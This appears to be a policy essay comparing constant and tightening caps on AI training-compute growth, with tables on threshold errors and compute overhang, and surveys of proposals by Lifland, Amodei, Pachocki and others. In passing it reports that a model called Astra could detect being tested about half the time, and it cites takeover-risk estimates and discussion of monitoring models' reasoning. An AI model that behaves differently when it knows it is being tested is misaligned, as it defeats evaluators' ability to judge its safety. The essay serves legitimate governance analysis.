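The tightening rule gives more time near the threshold, but in every year before the seventh it allows larger models than the constant 0.286 does. On the invented curve, the chance of success in year 5 is 17% under the tightening rule and 9% under the constant one. After year 7 the order reverses, and in year 9 the figures are 83% and 91%. Over all the years, the differences almost exactly cancel, so if attackers made the same number of attempts every year and nobody used the time to prepare, the two rules would lead to about the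 same number of successful attacks. Tightening is worthwhile only if a year near the threshold is more useful than a year far from it.

These schedules also hold only if the cap counts gains from better algorithms. If it limits only physical compute, and algorithms add 0.4 OOM a year, developers cross the last OOM in 13 months at the faster rate and 20 months at the slower one. Tightening then delays that crossing by seven months instead of three years.

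The gain would be larger if better algorithms depend on compute for experiments. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) makes that assumption, and in its model halving the growth of compute also halves the growth of time horizons. Cutting compute growth from 0.5 to 0.2 OOM a year would then slow progress by 60%, as assumed in the simple schedule. But the regulator would have to slow the growth of experimental compute as well as training compute, and the model assumes that AI cannot improve software quickly without more compute.

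### When the estimate is wrong

The estimate of 2 OOMs could easily be off by 1 OOM in either direction. This table shows when developers would reach the true threshold.

| True threshold | 0.5 throughout | 0.5, then 0.2 | 0.286 throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| x = 1 | year 2 | year 2 | year 3.5 |
| x = 2 | year 4 | year 7 | year 7 |
| x = 3 | year 6 | year 12 | year 10.5 |

If the true threshold is at x = 1, tightening gains no time, because developers reach it before the slower rate begins. The constant 0.286 would have gained a year and a half. If the threshold is at x = 3, developers take six years longer to reach it under tightening than at a steady 0.5. Only three of those extra years are clearly wasted, because they fall between x = 1 and x = 2, where models turn out to be fairly harmless. The other three fall in the OOM just before the threshold.

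Suppose the regulator gives x = 2 a 50% chance and x = 1 and x = 3 a 25% chance each. Both rules then take seven years on average to reach the threshold. The last OOM before the threshold takes an average of 4.25 years under the tightening rule and 3.5 under the constant rule. But in the worst case, x = 1, it takes only two years under the tightening rule. A regulator who mostly fears an early threshold should therefore prefer the constant rule, and progress on cyber tasks did come faster than AISI forecast.

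The regulator can reduce this weakness by starting to tighten sooner. If the forecast could miss by 1 OOM and the yearly step is 0.5 OOMs, the safety buffer described earlier is 1.5 OOMs, so the slower rate would begin at x = 0.5. Developers would then reach x = 1 in year 3.5, as under the constant rule, but would need 8.5 years to reach x = 2 and 13.5 to reach x = 3.

Revising the estimate also helps. If tests at x = 1.5 show that the threshold is at x = 3, the regulator can return to 0.5 until x = 2 and then slow down again. Developers then arrive in year 10.5 instead of year 12.

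### The case for slowing late

In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress, argued that regulators should aim to gain most of their time late in an intelligence explosion. Going too fast is riskier then, they argued, and the AIs available are capable enough to help with safety research and governance. They criticised rules that hold AI research to a constant share of a company's computing power because most of the time gained comes while models are still fairly weak.

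The argument also applies to growth allowances. Both seven-year schedules take three years longer than steady growth of 0.5 OOM a year. The constant rule adds a year and a half to each of the two OOMs, while the tightening rule adds all three years to the last one. If an extra year in the last OOM is worth w times as much as one in the first, the extra time is worth 1.5 + 1.5w under the constant rule and 3w under the tightening rule, so tightening is better whenever w is more than 1. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* gives further reasons to think w is more than 1. When very dangerous models are close, people have a clearer idea of what such models look like, and there may be new political openings.

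Lifland and colleagues add a caveat that could push w below 1. If a company cannot stop rivals from stealing its models or distilling them (training a cheaper model on their outputs), spending more time at low ability might be good, because rivals would have less to copy. They would otherwise get everything the company gained by growing quickly in the early years.

Their preferred regime would limit risk directly. Outside assessors would estimate each company's risk for a coming period, and the government would require it to stay below a limit, for example a 1% chance per month of an existential catastrophe. The example starts from a guess that AI would take 1.5 years to go from fully automating coding to outperforming top human experts at nearly all mental work. They put the chance of an irreversible AI takeover at 75% if development continues at full speed, and at around 40% under their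 regime. Three companies that each ran a 1% risk every month for 18 months would together create a risk of about 42%. They acknowledge that this limit is enormously high by aviation standards, and that companies might struggle to meet even that.

A limit on risk automatically tightens the compute allowance, and can do so very abruptly. Suppose a regulator let the chance of success on the invented curve rise by the same number of percentage points each year, reaching 50% in year 7. Developers could increase compute 23-fold (about 1.4 OOM) in the first year, but by only 0.19 OOM in the second and 0.07 OOM in the seventh. If the true threshold were at x = 1, they would pass it in the first year. Equal risk increments are therefore dangerous if the regulator has misjudged where the curve lies, even though they are the most efficient schedule when the curve is known.

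By the end of November, the same group was publishing doubts about waiting. In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) compares a regime that acts only on dangerous models to a driver who plans to brake near the edge of a cliff. Even a driver who can see the edge should not do this, because the brakes may work less well than expected. Westover argues that slowing down now also lets a company prove to rivals and foreign governments that it is serious, whereas a promise to stop later is hard to believe and might leave too little time for an international agreement. In August, Lifland and colleagues had raised a related worry that a government planning to wait may change its mind, or may not agree that it is time to act until models have passed more dangerous milestones.

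These arguments weaken the case for growing at full speed early on, but not the case for growing more slowly later. A regulator could slow growth in both periods, though this would lengthen the overall delay.

### Whether anyone can tell when to tighten

Defenders of a constant rule can say that nobody can judge how close the threshold is well enough to act on it, and the record described in the previous section supports them. But setting a constant rate well still takes an estimate of that distance. The rate of 0.286 OOMs per year came from dividing an estimated 2 OOMs by seven years. A regulator could choose a rate without any estimate, as Nardo did with 0.2 OOM, but would then have no particular reason to believe that the rate was slow enough, or that it needed to be that slow.

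A constant rule does avoid the need to be right at one particular moment. A tightening rule can come close to this advantage if the trigger is a test result, such as a model completing most steps of a dangerous task, and if the regulator tightens after one warning but loosens only when several tests agree. This will work less well for hard cyberattacks, because a single year's growth at the faster rate might take models from the first warning past the threshold. For those attacks, the early rate would also have to be modest, or the regulator would have to test during the year.

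### Gaming and lobbying

A tightening rule rewards low test scores, and it also invites lobbying. Lifland and colleagues expect AI companies to press risk assessors to find their models safe, and think it would be hard to build an institution that can resist. They also worry that officials could use a judgment about risk to punish a company they dislike, and nobody could prove the judgment was biased. A compute rule, by contrast, applies to every large company equally. Westover thinks today's assessments would end up approving dangerous development.

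The blogger thezvi doubts that anyone can write a requirement for risk reports that a determined company could not game. He notes that Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework for California's AI safety law alongside its own policy. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects to plans like Amodei's in remarks reproduced in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). He argues that such plans make the regulator a single point of failure, and that rules aimed at laboratories with many lawyers let those laboratories write the rules.

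This is a strong objection, but a constant rule attracts lobbying too. Companies would fight over the rate, the starting date and what counts as training compute, though only once instead of every year. A regulator can keep much of that advantage with a tightening allowance by writing the formula into the rule beforehand and having outside testers supply only the measurements.

An allowance that tightens gradually also gives a developer less to gain from disputing the regulator's estimate than one that drops suddenly. Under the rule that drops from 0.5 to 0.2 at x = 1, a developer near that line who persuades the regulator to move the estimate by 0.1 OOM gains an extra 0.3 OOM of growth, which doubles the size of its next run. If each year's allowance were instead a quarter of the estimated distance still to go, the same change in the estimate would alter the next run by only 6%. The allowance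 would start at 0.5 OOM and fall to 0.28 in the third year and 0.12 in the sixth. Training compute would approach the estimated threshold but not reach it unless the regulator revised the estimate. A developer would still gain from a steady bias across many disputes.

### Compute overhang

Critics of late slowing say that it creates a compute overhang, which developers could use for a sudden jump if the rule ended. AI Impacts suggests measuring the overhang as the gap, in orders of magnitude, between the training compute leading laboratories use and what they could quickly use if allowed.

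Suppose that without any cap compute would grow by 0.5 OOM a year.

| Year | Overhang if growth is 0.5, then 0.2 | Overhang if growth is 0.286 throughout |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | none | 0.4 OOM |
| 4 | 0.6 OOM | 0.9 OOM |
| 7 | 1.5 OOMs | 1.5 OOMs |
| 10 | 2.4 OOMs | 2.1 OOMs |

A rule that tightens late builds more overhang than no cap, but until year 7 it builds less than a constant rule that arrives at the same time. If either rule collapsed in year 5 and developers caught up completely, they would reach x = 2.5, with a slightly smaller jump under the tightening rule. After year 7, the tightening rule falls further behind the uncapped path than the constant rule does.

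AI Impacts points out that overhang causes a burst of progress only if the rule ends suddenly or developers evade it, and only if they can then catch up to where they would have been. They are unlikely to catch up completely, because developers learn from each run how to do the next one, and earlier models help with research and bring in revenue to pay for more chips. They could still make up much of the gap. If rules end abruptly because a rival country pulls ahead, everyone may also be in a hurry.

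A regulator can plan for what follows a ceiling, as AI Impacts recommends. It prefers a ceiling that rises gradually to one that simply expires. Under a tightening rule, that would mean letting the allowance grow at a set rate in the years after the safeguards are ready, so that developers use up the overhang slowly. Lifland and colleagues think overhang is a worse problem for international agreements than for domestic rules, because agreements could last long enough to leave a great deal of compute idle. In their international plan, they propose "mutually assured compute destruction" to deter countries from breaking the agreement.

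### Limits on research compute

Several proposals would not limit the size of training runs, or would do so only as a backstop. Heim and Koessler would use training compute only as a first filter, which catches more models every year. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* estimates that between 103 and 306 models will exceed the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028. A filter selects runs for testing without limiting how fast the largest may grow, so it is compatible with either kind of growth allowance.

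Larsen and Dean's cap on research that makes models more capable would cover the experiments that a cap on single runs misses. In their illustration, capabilities research falls from 64% to 19% of a company's compute, while the share that serves customers rises from 19% to 51%. Companies would log every job on their chips, classify each job as capabilities work or not, and publish the totals for an independent auditor to check. Larsen and Dean count any work that improves capabilities as capabilities work, even if it also improves safety, and acknowledge many borderline cases.

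In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) argues that nearly every restriction needs audits of compute use, including rules that never mention compute, because a company could otherwise do the forbidden work on unmonitored chips. A growth allowance needs these audits for the same reason.

Lifland and colleagues suggested a stricter split in August. Companies would spend at least 70% of their compute on serving outside customers and 25% on safety research, and could use the remaining 5% for capabilities work. They would publish all code and results from the safety research. An auditor would then not have to decide what counts as safety research, because a company that used this compute to make its models more capable would be sharing the gains with its competitors.

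A government could also tax research compute progressively below a hard cap, so that each additional slice costs more than the last, and cap single training runs as a backstop against evasion. The caps would guard against dangers that may arise suddenly, such as losing control of a model, while the tax would suit harms that build up gradually and that society needs time to adapt to. Both the caps and the tax would need revising as evidence came in.

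A fixed share is still a constant rule, with the weakness that Lifland and colleagues identified. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, proposes a conditional version. Regulators would specify which kinds of automated AI research could pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. Once a company crossed a threshold, incentives would push it to put resources into spreading existing AI more widely or making further automation safer. Because these incentives would start only at a threshold, they would not slow anyone down before the danger appears, but they would depend on recognising the threshold in time.

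### Successive limits on prediction error

Pachocki's limits would be based partly on prediction error instead of compute. In OpenAI's post, he proposes that developers agree on a first limit and state what they must achieve before moving to the next one, such as developing a successor to today's monitoring of models' written reasoning. He also wants shared methods for testing the next generation of models, and for challenging the arguments that they are safe, to be ready when developers first use those models.

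Pachocki's limit differs from both growth allowances because it doesn't depend on a date. A cap of 0.2 OOM lets compute grow whether or not anyone has learned to monitor the models, whereas Pachocki's limit would stay in place until someone had. His limit would also account for better pretraining algorithms, since they lower the loss just as more compute does. A developer that matched a large model with far less compute, as Magic claims to have done, could stay under a compute cap but would still face the same loss limit.

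A binding limit based on loss would also give laboratories a motive to cheat. They now try to get the lowest loss they can, but a laboratory close to the limit might prefer to train on data that made its model better at research and its score on the agreed test slightly worse. Auditors would need to choose the test text after training had begun, and probably use several kinds of text.

A loss limit can also leave little margin for error where the measure is coarse. Pachocki expects the next transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70. If the first limit were 0.70 and the dangerous ability appeared at 0.72, developers would reach it without breaking the rule. Setting the limit at 0.74 would protect against that error but leave very little room below the 0.76 that OpenAI has already reached. Compute limits have the same safety buffer problem.

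### Capability thresholds with matching safeguards

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might develop advanced AI first. But he argues that developers need to slow down enough to be safe. His five principles for legislation would apply only to the leading companies. They cover risk assessments, mandatory tests, outside evaluators working within the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and the overall pace of development.

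Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Amodei prefers capability thresholds to compute caps for controlling the pace of frontier AI. In his essay, he proposes letting the authorities block the training or use of a model that passes certain thresholds "without corresponding improvements in safety and security". A qualified government agency would set the thresholds, and the essay gives no values for them.

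In the earlier example, the rule does not limit growth until x = 2, then stops it completely until the safeguards are ready. If compute grows at 0.5 OOM a year, developers reach the threshold in year 4. If the safeguards take three years, there is no delay, but if they take seven, developers wait at the threshold for three years. A company that wants to go faster therefore has a reason to spend more on safeguards. A growth allowance does not give it that reason, because it would hold every developer back until year 7 even if the safeguards had been ready for years.

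The disadvantage is that developers slow down only at the point where a mistake does the most harm. A developer growing at 0.5 OOM a year reaches that point without having slowed, and if the threshold is 1 OOM nearer than the tests suggest, the rule does nothing. Westover also doubts that anyone yet knows, even in theory, how to make a convincing case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. If that is right, the authorities would have to choose between an indefinite stop and approving models on weak arguments, under heavy pressure to approve. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, accepts that such disputed judgments are unavoidable but still supports giving the government the power to block, since the alternative is to trust the companies' own weighing of the risks. He prefers caps on research compute as the main way of slowing down.

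### Waiting periods

Amodei's speed limit is a waiting period, initially 60 to 90 days, during which a developer could not use a significantly more capable model to improve the capabilities of later ones. A qualified agency could extend the period. According to Freedom Bunker, he compares it to a control rod, which keeps a nuclear reaction from running away. The wait would also give researchers time to study a new model before developers used it to help build its successor.

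Anthropic is trying a 14-day version on its own models. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that this version applies to models that advance the frontier, and that during the 14 days the company may still use a model for security and safety research if it has judged the model safe. Anthropic has separately moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to better protect the model's parameters and improve its alignment. Smaller internal research continues.

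Lifland has estimated what each of these would achieve.

| Measure | Delay to AI that fully automates AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90 days, starting January 2027 | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
| 14 days, kept up throughout | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |

The figures are medians from wide distributions, and the first row is based on the generous assumption that the wait applies to every small improvement in a model. He estimates that the pretraining delay, which does not stop research, postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

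A waiting period of constant length has the advantage that its effect grows as progress speeds up. If effective compute grows by 1 OOM a year, a 75-day wait keeps the models that do research about 0.2 OOM behind the newest ones. If AI pushes the pace up to 3 OOMs a year, the same wait keeps them 0.6 OOM behind, and the regulator does not have to locate a threshold or change the rule. Lifland and colleagues, who suggested a lag of perhaps nine months, found in their modelling that it allows faster progress than compute minimums when AI ability is low and slower progress when it is high, which is the pattern they want. They also think the lag may be acceptable to people who doubt that AI will rapidly improve itself, since on that view the rule is a small burden.

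To enforce a deployment lag, auditors would have to look at what a model was doing and decide whether it was assisting AI research, and the exemption for safety work makes this harder. A lag also doesn't limit research that people do without the newest model, so a developer could still scale up compute as fast as it liked. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) judge caps on research compute to be about as good as lags or slightly better. They think combining the two would be best, because a cap slows progress immediately while a lag has longer-term benefits, but they say they may well change their minds.

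### Those who want a ban, and those who oppose slowing

Some critics want a ban or a pause rather than a choice between growth rates. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that US Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to outlaw "superintelligent" AI permanently. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international slowdown. He would resume only if negotiation failed and China seemed set on racing, and then as slowly as possible. He thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowing, more than any country's lead would allow.

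Supporters of stopping disagree about whether companies and countries should do so unilaterally. *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, by the blogger thezvi, defends calls for them to do so. Alexander supports a global pause but fears that, without one, unilateral stopping would weaken the people best placed to make AI safer.

President Trump has taken the opposite position. He has argued that the risk of China closing the gap calls for milder rules, and has warned that strict regulation could slow American progress, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

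The size of the US lead limits any national allowance, constant or tightening. ChinaTalk puts China six to seven months behind the US, or 13 to 14 months if it could not learn from American models and methods. It expects restrictions on American companies' compute to erase a good part of the lead but probably not all of it, since Chinese companies would have less to learn from. Lifland and colleagues estimate that China would need about a year to catch up if the US halted.

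One country acting alone therefore could not follow a tightening rule that takes three years longer than steady growth. Suppose it could delay by one year, reaching x = 2 in year 5 instead of year 4. At a constant 0.4 OOM per year, it would spend 2.5 years on the last OOM. Growing at 0.5 until x = 1 and then at 0.33, it would spend three. Tightening would add six months to the last OOM, and a well-protected lead might matter more than either schedule. Under an international agreement, a longer delay would increase this difference, but also the overhang if the agreement failed.

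### What anyone has adopted

No government appears to have adopted a constant or tightening cap on the growth of training compute. The EU's compute threshold adds duties for developers of large models but doesn't limit the models' size. Six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September, but it is voluntary. Amodei welcomes it but warns that a single company going back on its commitments could endanger the public.

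Companies' actions so far have been mostly voluntary and are hard to check. Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to admitting outside evaluators, though thezvi reports that the evaluators are not getting full employee-like access. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for the delayed training run or will see it begin, and that Anthropic decides what counts as capabilities or safety work in its 14-day trial. But Anthropic disclosed a delay of more than a month in its share prospectus in October, where a false statement would carry legal risk, so some delay probably happened.

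Competition makes such restraint hard to maintain. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026) notes that OpenAI's 2025 safety framework allows it to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It also reports that Astra could tell about half the time that it was being tested, and that before OpenAI released the model, testers told the company they could not determine whether it was safe.

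A binding rule would have to come through Congress, which is more plausible since the November elections. 80,000 Hours' *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* counts at least 250 Democrats in the next House and 56 in the Senate, and estimates that an AI bill could probably get the 60 Senate votes needed to overcome a filibuster. But Trump opposes binding AI regulation and can veto it, and an override takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. The plan considers narrower measures most likely to get that much support, such as requiring companies to protect their models from theft before they train more powerful ones, and tightening export controls on chips. Better protection against theft would remove one of the main reasons for using the slow years early.
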